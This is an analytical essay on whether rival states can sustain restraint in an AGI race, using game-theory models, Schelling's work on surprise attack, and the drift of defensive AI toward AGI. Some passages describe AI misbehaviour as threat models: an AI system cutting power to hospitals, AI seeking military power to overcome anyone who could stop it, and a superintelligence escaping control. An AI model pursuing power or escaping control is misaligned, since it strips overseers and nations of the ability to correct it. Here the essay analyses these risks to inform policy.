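Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a leader and a laggard. Each chooses between pausing, which is safe, and racing, which improves its chance of winning but brings a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it does win. They measure the cost of that catastrophe in units of a safe win. If the winner takes everything and both states are fairly certain what it takes to build superintelligence, their formulas say that a state will pause alongside a pausing rival if the cost is at least

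5.2 × (the rival's chance of winning if both do the same) − 1.

If Arland and Borovia each have a 50 percent chance of winning, a joint pause holds when a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a win is good. If Arland's chance is 88 percent and Borovia's is 12, Arland will pause if Borovia does, however mild the catastrophe, because it expects to win anyway. Borovia will pause only if a catastrophe is at least 3.6 times as bad as a win is good. If it is twice as bad, Arland pauses whatever Borovia does, and Borovia races to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion".

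In this model, the weaker state is more likely to break a standoff because it has little to lose by gambling. A leading state that wants the standoff to last may have to give the weaker state more to lose, perhaps by sharing medicines or defensive software.

Cassia, by contrast, can't build AGI for the next two years, so it has no decision to make, though it has almost as much at stake as anyone. It gets 0 if the others wait. If one of them activates, Cassia suffers either the catastrophe or, unless the winner is a friend, domination. Its promise to wait means little for now, but its inability to activate simplifies the calculation for everyone else. Arland needs to be sure only of the handful of states that could activate, which is far easier than being sure of all 192.

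In *Who's Driving?*, Young (2025) models a race that new developers keep joining at random, and in which states differ in computing power, expertise and appetite for risk. Cooperation can last if shared knowledge is valuable enough, inspections are affordable and punishment is severe. But these conditions don't account for the differences between states, so the result doesn't show whether a reckless newcomer would accept the terms that suit everyone else.

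Some states without AGI programmes have influence by other means. The Netherlands has no leading AI company, but a Dutch firm makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes an executive council that starts with only the United States and China and may later admit states with significant power or this sort of leverage. A small council can react quickly, but it would leave Cassia dependent on a bargain in which it had no vote. Cassia might reasonably prefer to host Arland's data centres in return for a share of whatever Arland wins.

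### Careful development is not the same as waiting

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, offer the clearest account of when two states can hold back, but their states hold back from haste. Each chooses between a careful "baseline" and an accelerated programme that spends less on reducing risk. The model has four quantities:

- A is what a state gets by developing AGI first.
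- B is what it gets by coming second. It is positive, because the second state can still adopt the technology.
- x is the chance that a careful state comes first against an accelerating one, and it lies between 0 and 0.5.
- c is the cost that both states pay if either accelerates, through accidents, misuse or war.

Two careful states each have an even chance of coming first. By accelerating alone, a state raises its chance from 0.5 to 1 − x and pays c. Acceleration is therefore the better choice, whatever the rival does, if

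(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the left side is 0.25 × 8, or 2. If c is 1, a state gets 6 when both are careful and 7 when it accelerates alone. Both therefore accelerate and get 5 each, as in any prisoner's dilemma. If c is 3, accelerating alone brings only 5, so two careful states have no reason to change. But if both are already accelerating, each gets 3, and one that slowed down alone would get 1, so they could also be stuck accelerating, as in the stag hunt.

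Because the race lasts for years, Abraham and colleagues also let the two states choose again in every round. AGI may arrive in any round, which ends the game. Until then, each state collects interim benefits from the AI it already has, such as better medicine or stronger cyber defence. Both states can then adopt a "grim trigger" strategy, in which they stay careful until one of them accelerates, and then both accelerate permanently.

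Suppose that in the case that failed above, with c at 1, each state receives an interim benefit per round: 1 if both are careful, 0.8 if both accelerate, and 1.5 if it accelerates alone. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round, the grim trigger works. Excluding the 6 that AGI is worth on average in either case, staying careful brings 9.0 and cheating brings 7.0, because a state that cheats gains for one round and then, on average, does slightly worse for many. If the chance is 50 percent per round, staying careful brings 1.00 and cheating brings 1.15, so the agreement fails.

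Interim benefits can therefore keep two rivals from breaking their agreement when AGI is far away, but they become less effective as it gets close. This makes an agreement between Arland and Borovia less stable, because their engineers already know roughly what to do next. The effect of interim benefits does suggest, however, that the two states' defensive systems could help keep the peace simply by being useful, provided that a breach would put those benefits at risk.

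Even in this model's good outcome, somebody builds AGI. Abraham and colleagues assume that exactly one of the two countries will develop it, however careful they are, and mention the case where nobody ever does only as a possible extension. In much of the literature on restraint, the good outcome also involves somebody building AGI. When both states pause in Roussel and colleagues' model, one of them still wins, but does so safely. Gan gives the example of a 36-month pause, after which development restarts.

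*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two rivals that can race or "pace" themselves by advancing only as fast as safety research does. The danger grows as the leading system gets further ahead of that research. If the danger is low, only racing is an equilibrium when the two start level. If it is moderate, both racing and pacing are equilibria. If it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Fudenberg and Koh have companies in mind, but think their results might also apply to the United States and China. They find that faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, partly because a pacing state then gives up less. That reason would not apply to a state that never intended to activate AGI.

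Permanent waiting is harder to support than careful progress. If Arland stopped for good in the game of Abraham and colleagues, Borovia could develop AGI slowly, avoid the cost c and collect the full 10. Arland would then get 2, when it could have averaged 6 by also proceeding carefully. The stag hunt essay avoids this result only because its q applies to anyone who builds superintelligence, at any speed. For waiting to last, Arland and Borovia would have to keep believing that even a patient, well-funded programme would probably carry a risk above the threshold, while their own safety researchers tried to reduce that risk.

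## How fear of a rival leads to activation

Arland and Borovia could both conclude that AGI is too dangerous to activate and still activate it, because each suspects that the other is about to. Thomas Schelling analysed this kind of fear in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a RAND paper written half a century before his essay on rearmament. The paper became a chapter of his 1960 book, *The Strategy of Conflict*.

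### The burglar downstairs

Schelling imagines a householder who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to, or because he thinks the householder expects *him* to. Each further guess about what the other expects seems to add a reason to fire, so even a slight temptation to shoot could grow until one of them does. Schelling asks whether this could happen to two people who reason correctly.

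In his simplest game it can't. Peace is worth 1 to each side. A surprise attack is worth 0.5 to the attacker and −0.5 to the victim, and both get 0 if they attack at the same moment. Each side also has a known probability of attacking when it shouldn't, through panic or a mistake. If that probability is 20 percent for both, choosing peace is worth 0.64 on average and choosing to attack is worth 0.4, so both choose peace and each side's chance of attacking stays at 20 percent. In general, if a successful surprise is worth h to the attacker and −h to the victim, peace holds as long as each side's probability of a wrongful attack is below 1 − h, which is 50 percent here. If one side is above that limit, the other attacks in self-defence, and the first side, knowing this, attacks too.

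Because the standoff has no end date, even a small yearly risk could eventually add up to more than the 50 percent limit. Schelling also considers a game in which the two sides take turns and either may slip at any turn. The players must then consider the total probability of a slip over all the remaining turns. At 1 percent per turn, the total passes 50 percent if 69 or more turns remain, and whoever moves first attacks immediately. A government that looked seventy years ahead might therefore activate its AGI today, even if the danger this year was only 1 percent. However, few governments look that far ahead, and Arland would enjoy each peaceful year as it came, whereas Schelling's players collect the reward for peace only at the end.

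### False alarms

Schelling did find two ways for fear to reinforce itself. One is through visible nervousness. If the householder's hand shakes more as he gets more frightened, the burglar sees it and gets more frightened too, and an accidental shot becomes more likely as each reacts to the other.

The other mechanism works even on calm people if they rely on an imperfect warning system. A radar operator can mistake a seagull for an attacking plane, or dismiss a real attack as a seagull. For a given budget, reducing one error makes the other more common. A state that becomes more afraid of attack will respond to weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its rival then has more to fear and does the same.

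The risk of activation depends on how strongly each state reacts to its rival. Suppose each of two states has a 2 percent chance per year of activating its system on a false alarm even when it trusts the other. Each then adds half of the chance it thinks the other has of activating, and both chances rise to 4 percent. If each adds nine-tenths instead of half, both rise to 20 percent.

Arland could mistake a harmless rise in Borovia's electricity use for a sign that Borovia is secretly training an AGI. Suppose Arland initially puts the chance of secret training at 2 percent. Electricity use would jump in nine out of ten years with secret training, but also in one out of ten years without it, for example because Borovia had extended its defensive system to more hospitals. After one jump, Arland should raise its estimate to about 16 percent. If a second, independent and equally reliable sign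 follows, such as an unexplained order for chips, the estimate should rise to about 62 percent. In the stag hunt example with a 12 percent risk of catastrophe, Arland had to be 81 percent sure that Borovia would wait before it would wait too. One sign would leave Arland just sure enough to wait, but two would lead it to activate its own system. An innocent Borovia would show both signs only about once in a hundred years, but the standoff is supposed to last indefinitely, so such a false alarm would probably happen eventually.

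Mazarr expects something similar if rivals threaten to attack each other's AI programmes. He thinks each side would watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia", because nobody will know exactly when a programme becomes dangerous.

Both sides would be safer if both demanded stronger evidence before acting. But as Schelling points out, neither can check that the other has done so, because this standard is largely a rule about how officials will read ambiguous evidence in some future crisis. He suggests steps that a rival can see, such as reducing one's own ability to achieve surprise or paying to improve the rival's warning system. He compares the two sides to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on the vault. If one of them can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him. Similarly, Arland could pay to fit its own data centres with electricity meters that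 Borovia can read.

That would not protect them from mischief by others. Schelling mentions Arthur Lee Burns, who studied how a third party might provoke a war between two suspicious powers by doing something that either of them could have done. A criminal gang that broke into Arland's shield during a tense week could unintentionally have the same effect.

### Tan's preemption game

Schelling's householder is safe if nobody shoots him, but a catastrophe in an AGI race could kill those who waited as well as those who acted. David Tan, a finance researcher, builds his paper *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* around this difference (first posted in December 2025, revised in May 2026).

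Two states compete to activate AGI. The one that does so first is the leader and the other is the follower. The model has five quantities:

- V is the value of the prize if the AGI works as intended.
- π is the probability that it does.
- D is what each state loses in a catastrophe if it doesn't.
- I is what the leader invests in activation.
- S is the follower's share of the prize.

On average the leader gets

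L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

and the follower gets

F = SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected cost of catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, because the follower suffers from the leader's mistake as much as the leader does. A state that has to choose between leading and following subtracts one line from the other, and the catastrophe cancels:

L − F = (1 − 2S)πV − I.

If the follower's share is less than half, leading is better than following whenever the prize is above what Tan calls the preemption threshold:

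V > I / ((1 − 2S)π).

D is not in this formula, so a worse catastrophe does nothing to make leading less attractive than following. It does affect whether leading is worth anything in itself. L is positive only if the prize is above the survival threshold:

V > (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π).

Between the two thresholds lies the "suicide region", where a state activates to avoid coming second even though it expects to lose by activating.

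Suppose the investment is 10, the AGI has an even chance of being safe, each state loses 100 in a catastrophe, and the follower gets no share of the prize. The preemption threshold is then 10/0.5, or 20, and the survival threshold is (10 + 50)/0.5, or 120. If the prize is 60, the leader's expected payoff is 30 − 50 − 10, or −30, and the follower's is −50. Arland would rather lose 30 than 50, so it activates, even though both states would get 0 if neither activated.

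The size of the region is the survival threshold minus the preemption threshold, or 100 in this case. (The paper reverses the subtraction but correctly concludes that the region grows with D.) If the loss from a catastrophe is 200 instead of 100, the survival threshold rises to 220 and the preemption threshold stays at 20.

Even the survival threshold is too low for the two states together, because the leader ignores the follower's losses in a catastrophe. Counting both states' losses raises the threshold in the example from 120 to 220. If Arland activated for a prize of 150, it would gain 15 on average and Borovia would lose 50.

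A race also leaves less time to make the AGI safer. Tan assumes that the probability of safety, π, grows with the time τ spent on research according to π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ measures how fast researchers learn. If λ is 0.1 per year, π reaches 0.5 after about seven years and 0.75 after about fourteen. With a prize of 60, the seven extra years would raise the leader's average payoff from −30 to +10, although the follower would still lose 25 on average. They would also lower the preemption threshold from 20 to about 13, because states have more reason to seize a safer AGI.

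### The missing option

Tan contrasts his result with nuclear deterrence. He gives the threshold for a nuclear first strike as

V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π,

where π is now the probability that the strike disarms the enemy. Here D matters a great deal, and the more destructive the weapons are, the larger the prize has to be. In an article for the Lowy Institute, which presents the argument without the mathematics, the conclusion is that the world survived the nuclear arms race because the weapon itself made war irrational, and that AGI has no such safety valve.

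This nuclear threshold equals the survival threshold when the follower gets no share, and is 120 with the numbers above. The two cases differ only in the payoff from waiting. A nuclear state that waits gets 0 because its rival is also waiting, while a state that waits to activate AGI gets −50 because its rival in Tan's game has already activated.

He treats them differently because the follower has no second strike against a leader that dominates it in every field, so fear of retaliation might not stop Borovia from activating. Fear of the catastrophe still could, but the game compares only leading with being beaten to the lead, and has no outcome in which both states keep waiting.

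Restoring that outcome takes one extra assumption, that if both states try to activate, each has an even chance of leading. In the example, joint waiting is then worth 0 to Arland, and waiting while Borovia activates is worth −50, whatever the prize. The rest depends on the prize:

| Prize | Arland activates alone | Both activate | How sure Arland must be that Borovia will wait |
|---|---|---|---|
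| 10 | −55 | −52.5 | Arland waits in any case |
| 60 | −30 | −40 | 25% |
| 100 | −10 | −30 | 67% |
| 140 | +10 | −20 | No level is enough |

The suicide region, from 20 to 120, is a stag hunt. Arland will keep its system off near the bottom of the region if it has a little trust that its rival will do the same, but near the top it has to be almost certain. Between 120 and 220 the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above 220, both states gain on average by activating.

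Restoring the option also reverses the effect of D, the damage from a catastrophe. If D doubles to 200, the confidence Arland needs in order to wait at a prize of 60 falls from 25 percent to 11 percent. A prize of 140, which had ruled out waiting, now produces a stag hunt in which Arland needs 43 percent confidence. The range of prizes that produce a stag hunt therefore widens as catastrophe gets worse, partly because it now includes prizes at which waiting used to be impossible.

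Tan's pessimism about "warning shots" needs the same correction. He considers a limited disaster, such as an AI system cutting power to hospitals to balance the grid. Even if it convinced governments that a full catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, he predicts that they would still race, because the harm from a catastrophe, D, cancels out when they compare racing with waiting. He is right if each government already expects the other to race, but if each still expects the other to wait, the prospect of a worse catastrophe gives both more reason to wait.

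Tan and the models that find restraint stable can both be right, because they cover different situations. Tan says that Abraham and colleagues study the choice before a race begins, whereas he studies a race already under way, in which each side takes the other's acceleration for granted. Arland and Borovia would begin the standoff in the first situation. Tan's game applies once one of them stops believing the standoff will hold, and it shows why a government that had warned of catastrophe for years might still activate its system within hours.

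He also argues that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they don't change the payoffs. This is a serious objection in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a stag hunt a pause can work by changing what each side expects the other to do. The pause will end if those expectations change back.

### Trusting oneself more than the rival

So far both states have had the same chance of building a safe AGI. Tan also considers a state that thinks its own engineers are more careful than its rival's. If the follower gets no share, the advantage of leading becomes

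L − F = π(self)V − I + D(π(self) − π(rival)).

The catastrophe term no longer cancels out. Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium", the value a state places on keeping a careless rival from going first. If Arland gives its own AGI a 50 percent chance of being safe and Borovia's 40 percent, the premium is the 10-point difference times the catastrophe loss of 100, or 10. That equals the investment, so the preemption threshold falls from 20 to 0, and Arland would rather lead than follow for any prize, however small. The premium grows with Arland's fear of a catastrophe.

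Tan sees this reasoning in the public statements of people who run AI companies. Dario Amodei has argued that Anthropic needs to be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards, and Elon Musk presented xAI as a corrective to rivals he considered misaligned. Governments could easily think the same way. Arland and Borovia may each believe it is the careful one, and at least one of them will be wrong.

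The premium does less damage when joint waiting is possible, because Arland doesn't need to prevent an AGI that Borovia isn't going to activate. At a prize of 60, Arland's lower opinion of Borovia's engineers raises the confidence it needs that Borovia will wait from 25 percent to 33 percent. The change is noticeable, but waiting is still an equilibrium. The danger is that a state with a low opinion of its rival's engineers often distrusts its rival's promises too, and so may lack the confidence it needs to wait.

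### When each can see how close the other is

Tan expects better information about a rival to reduce fear early in a race. If reliable monitoring shows that Borovia can't activate an AGI for years, Arland doesn't need to preempt it and can spend more time on safety. Arland then activates only when the prize is above its own survival threshold.

Near the end of the race, the same monitoring can have the opposite effect. A state that learns its rival is about to finish may activate its own unsafe system in self-defence, when it might otherwise have kept working on it for another year. Tan calls this the "breakout" instability.

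Arland and Borovia would begin the standoff close to having an AGI, since both already know roughly how to build one. How calm they could stay depends on what their monitors can report. As long as neither has started training a model, each can confirm every day that the other is still months away. If both have a finished AGI in storage, perfect monitoring would show each that the other could be running it the same day. Cassia is less alarming because it is two years behind.

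Schelling would probably add that states can share information about their intentions as well as their capabilities. He admired the "open skies" proposal of 1955, which would have let the United States and the Soviet Union photograph each other's territory from the air. Schelling thought its purpose was partly to let the Soviet Union see that no American attack was coming. This works for bombers because they have to be fuelled and armed before they take off, but an order to load a stored model produces very little that can be photographed.

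Tan proposes combining monitoring with a shared prize to address the final sprint. In the example, the preemption threshold rises from 20 to 40 if the follower receives a quarter of the prize, and to 100 if it receives two-fifths. A share of about 45 percent raises the threshold to 220, the level at which activation is good for the two states together. To reach that level, the winner would have to give up nearly half the prize, and the follower would have to believe beforehand that the winner would share it.

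Tan also proposes that whoever leads should post collateral and forfeit it for activating an AGI that independent inspectors have not certified as safe. To reflect the harm to both states, the collateral would have to be 2D, which is 200 in the example, where the prize is 60. He concedes that nobody could post enough to cover a global catastrophe, and recommends smaller sums as a partial deterrent. That may work for companies under one government. But Arland and Borovia would first have to find someone they both trusted to hold the money, and a state that expected to dominate the world might not care about getting it back.

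### How much the first mover would win

In Root's models of competition between the United States and China, stability depends heavily on how much the winner stands to gain. In the simplest model, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated rounds of play, and the possibility of a preemptive strike, each of which makes the rivalry less stable.

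Repetition lets two rivals keep each other careful in the game of Abraham and colleagues, but their agreement depends on punishment in later rounds, and a state that has lost to a wonder weapon may be unable to punish anyone. In Root's models, cooperation becomes possible only when he includes dangers that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of AGI to others. The shared danger that cancels out in Tan's game can restrain Root's players because they can choose to cooperate.

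*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, explains how a lead might turn into domination. A country far enough ahead could use its AI to interfere with its rivals' AI development. It could then build an economic and industrial advantage, and eventually a military one, along with new weapons. The paper adds that an American superintelligence that escaped control could disempower both China and the United States, which for China would be no better than American domination.

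Tan's formula leaves out part of this fear. He writes that the follower loses its sovereignty, but if the leader's AGI works as intended, a follower without a share gets 0 in the formula, the same as if nobody had activated. Suppose instead that domination is as bad as catastrophe, so the follower gets −100 whether the AGI is safe or not. With a prize of 60, the confidence that Arland needs in Borovia then rises from 25 to 54 percent.

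Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the winner would dominate anyone. Those who expect it to do so seem to assume that some single step in capability gives power over everybody who has not yet taken it. Progress may be more continuous than that. If AI advances through thirty levels, a state at level 30 might overpower one at level 15 but have no decisive advantage over one at level 29. The winner would then need a long lead, and they give several reasons why a long lead is hard to get:

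- Power on the battlefield may depend mostly on having large numbers of weapons such as drones. A state with brilliant designs still has to manufacture them, and robotics has progressed slowly.
- Catching up may be cheaper than leading. If extra computing power and data bring smaller and smaller gains, the leader pays more for each step. A follower can also train its own model on the answers that the leader's model gives.
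- The follower can steal the model. On a five-level scale of security, in which the fifth level would stop the most capable states, they put AI companies at about the second or third.
- A state that sees itself falling behind can sabotage the leader's data centres or bomb them.

They accept that the first two reasons could fail together. If AI systems find better algorithms, which then produce AI systems that find still better ones, a lead of a few months could become very large before diminishing returns set in. They consider it a key uncertainty whether this would happen. The last two reasons are less reassuring for Arland than they seem, because a leader that expects theft or bombing has a reason to use its advantage before it disappears, and its rival has a reason to attack early.

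Their argument relies on these doubts. They start with the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to assume: 3 each if nobody races, 4 for racing alone, 0 for being left behind and 2 each if both race. Because a race increases the danger of war, misuse and loss of control, they lower the 2 to 1. This is still a prisoner's dilemma, since racing alone brings 4 and joint restraint only 3. If the winner can't dominate, the 4 should also be lower, and once it is below 3 the game becomes a stag hunt. The 0 should be higher too, and if it rises above 1, a state does better by holding back even when its rival races.

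A similar change has a large effect on Tan's example. If the follower catches up quickly and ends up with 30 percent of a prize of 60, Arland's payoff is −39 from leading and −41 from following. To justify waiting, Arland then has to be only 2.5 percent sure that Borovia will wait too. If the follower's share is more than a third, Arland has no reason to preempt.

A state can also act on its own to reduce the harm of coming second, as Frelinger and Mueller recommend to the United States. Unlike a share of the prize, this protection doesn't depend on a promise from the winner. If hardened networks and defences against AI-enabled weapons halved Arland's loss from domination, from 100 to 50, the confidence it needs would fall from 54 percent to 43.

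The evidence does not yet settle how large the first-mover advantage would be. Fearon argues, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, that nuclear deterrence would survive. This supports the sceptics, but it does not cover states without nuclear weapons. Arland also can't rely on its own view of the advantage, because Borovia may act on a different one. Suppose Arland agrees with the sceptics and will wait if it is at least 25 percent sure that Borovia will wait. Borovia agrees with Aschenbrenner that the first state with AGI wins everything, and will wait only if it is at least 54 percent sure that Arland will. If Borovia thinks Arland is as likely to activate as to wait, it is only 50 percent sure, so it will activate. If Arland expects this, it will try to activate first.

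## How a defensive programme moves towards AGI

Even if Arland and Borovia trusted each other completely, each would need to upgrade its defensive system regularly to keep it working. A long series of upgrades could turn the system into an AGI without either government having decided to build one.

### Keeping up with attackers

How good a defensive system has to be depends on the attacks it has to stop. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into a simulated British network, for instance, but the company's next models did.

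*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how quickly a defender would fall behind if it stopped developing its AI. The paper combines the results of 38 benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, into a single scale and places 179 models on it. The best models gained about 0.55 points a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The top ten models were within about 0.2 points of each other. If Arland had built its shield on the best of them and then stopped, an attacker that always had the tenth-best model would have caught up in a little over four months.

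Even if criminals stopped improving their tools when states did, Arland and Borovia would still have to worry about each other's systems. Suppose AGI is at 100 on some scale and both shields are at 80. Each government wants its shield to be one point better than its rival's, to be safe, and they take turns upgrading, with one upgrade every three months. Arland goes to 81, Borovia to 82 and Arland to 83. After five years one of them reaches 100, although neither has ever been more than a point ahead.

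A character in *The Investigation*, a 1959 novel by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, describes a similar race by comparing military computers to chess machines. He says a machine that calculates ten moves ahead always beats one that calculates eight or nine, so each side always needs a bigger computer. He expects parliaments to lose their vote on the spending, because the other side may take the lead while they debate. Turchin and Denkenberger give the passage in English in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*.

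### Covering more kinds of threat

Arland's shield started with three jobs: patching the grid, tracking missiles and scanning hospital records. A clever attacker would look for an attack that no single job fully covers. Terrorists might release a disease, break into hospital computers to hide the first cases and spread false rumours about the vaccine. Three narrow systems would each detect something slightly odd. A single system that read medical records, network logs and the news together would have a better chance of connecting these signs, so the ministry has a good reason to merge the three. But the merged system would be broader, and breadth is a large part of what makes a system an AGI.

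The ministry may not have to merge anything, because companies already sell cyber defence as one use of a general model. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presents a single Google model for coding, office work and cyber defence. A government that fears AGI may also strongly want a system just short of it, because that system would bring much of the military and scientific benefit and, the government hopes, little of the danger. Every state in the standoff therefore has a reason to build a system as close to AGI as it dares.

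Turchin and Denkenberger expect AI to spread through armed forces in much this way, from drones to logistics, targeting, communication and strategic planning. They list five functions that an advanced military AI would probably have:

- planning how to win a war
- controlling drones, ships and other forces directly
- warning of a nuclear attack and retaliating
- designing and manufacturing new weapons
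- attacking and defending computer networks

Arland's shield already does parts of the third and fifth jobs. Arland's generals could make a separate case for each of the other three, and a system that did all five could do a large share of the militarily relevant thinking that humans do.

Turchin and Denkenberger also argue that military power is a convergent goal for AI, meaning one that helps with almost any other goal, as money does for people. In their view, an AI with ambitions for the whole world, even kind ones, would seek military power because it would need to overcome anyone who could stop it. Since armies are also adopting more and more AI, Turchin and Denkenberger expect that "both tendencies will meet".

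Their case rests on argument and historical analogy. The argument about the AI's own goals does not obviously apply to a defensive system with a few limited tasks. The argument about armies assumes much less, only that officers will keep finding AI useful. They note that armies have rarely invested in basic science and that, when they wrote, companies were driving the AI race more than governments were. But once a military advantage is clear, governments can take over a field quickly, as they did with nuclear physics, rockets and computers in the 1940s.

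### No agreed test for AGI

The two governments could stop in time if their engineers knew which upgrade would produce AGI. The scale that Ho and colleagues built can show which of two models is more capable, but no point on it marks AGI. Its zero is the difficulty of one particular benchmark. The scale also reduces ability to a single number, which hides differences between skills. Several Claude models, for example, did better on a coding test than their overall scores predicted, and worse on a test that involved images. A defensive system could be better than any human at finding software flaws and still be poor at most other things, and experts could argue indefinitely about whether it was an AGI.

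In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies compare their models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Companies would adopt common limits and would not cross one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, agrees that pretraining loss is a good candidate for one such measure. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the idea of shared measures but pointed out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training.

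That stage can make a very large difference. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on Ho and colleagues' capability scale, a gap equal to about 16 months of progress by the best models. A state that had promised only to keep its pretraining loss constant could have made all of that progress without breaking that promise. The limit would even encourage it to do so, because reinforcement learning would be the obvious use for effort no longer spent on improving pretraining.

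A developer can also be unsure whether it has crossed a line that it drew itself. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company meets it if its models' capabilities are improving at twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is plausibly the reason. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR says that the company's July models may plausibly have crossed an early-warning threshold, but it agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

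These people were mostly looking at the same company's data, and the company was cooperating. Arland and Borovia would have less data and more reason to disagree. The problem probably won't go away on its own, because Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

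The two states could try to restrict what their engineers do instead of what the system can do. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, attempt to define which uses of computing power count as making AI more capable. The simplest rule would count everything an AI company does. They prefer a narrower one, so that companies can still do safety research, but they would rather count a harmless activity by mistake than overlook one that speeds up AI. They also say the boundaries are too fuzzy for a perfect classification. A strict rule would probably forbid much of the routine work on Arland's shield, while a looser one would let the drift continue.

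### Systems that help to build their successors

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all such work could design better machines. Salvaggio (2026) quotes Good in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* and is sceptical of the similar claims that AI companies now make. But a defensive system could speed up its own development long before it reached the level Good described. To patch the grid's software, it has to read and write code well, and much of AI research consists of writing code to test ideas.

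The most detailed evidence concerns Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an 11-week investigation of the company by METR. METR's researchers studied internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. They tentatively attributed about 80 percent of this acceleration to AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

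These figures are rough. The acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also acknowledges that readers can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that its investigators found most informative. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion.

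Others explain the same acceleration differently. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would also buy them more computing power for experiments, and that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration after allowing for this. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI's rate of progress also roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. AI agents were not yet good enough to have caused this. Anthropic's progress sped up by about as much in late 2025, so it may have got the same benefit from this training a year later.

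Google DeepMind has given two rather different accounts of how much AI contributes to its own progress. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) reported no significant speed-up in the company's AI progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment. On 29 November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that AI helping to improve AI had been a major factor in the company's recent gains. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company had released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks, and that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process could run without people.

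Both statements may be true. If each advance is harder to find than the last, AI could be doing a large part of the work while the overall pace stays the same. October's account is based on measurements, whereas November's is an executive's judgement at a time when investors reward such claims. The evidence suggests that AI now helps noticeably with AI research, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

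Arland could forbid its shield from working on AI. But the shield is itself software, and an intruder who broke into it could do more harm than one who broke into the grid. Arland will therefore want the shield, as the best flaw-finder available, to check its own code. After that, letting the shield make the repairs, and then make itself run a little faster, would seem like ordinary maintenance.

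### How breakout time shrinks

Better algorithms let a state do more with the same chips, so they can quickly undermine a limit on chips. Suppose that training an AGI with today's algorithms takes 10²⁷ operations, and that each state's permitted chips can perform 10²⁶ a year. A state that breaks the agreement then needs ten years, which gives its rivals plenty of time to notice.

Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. If that continues, a state that starts its dash t years after the agreement needs

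10 / 6ᵗ years.

After one year the dash takes 20 months, and after two years it takes about three months. Other estimates of algorithmic progress are lower. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an older figure of about three times a year. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) mentions a historical rate of one doubling every 16 months, or about 1.7 times a year. The breakout times would be:

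| Yearly gain in efficiency | At the start | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 10 years | 6 years | 3.5 years | 2 years |
| 3 times | 10 years | 40 months | 13 months | 4 months |
| 6 times | 10 years | 20 months | 3 months | 17 days |

A slower rate therefore only delays the problem. If AI assistance doubled the highest rate, so that each year brought two years' worth of progress, breakout time would take only one year to fall to three months.

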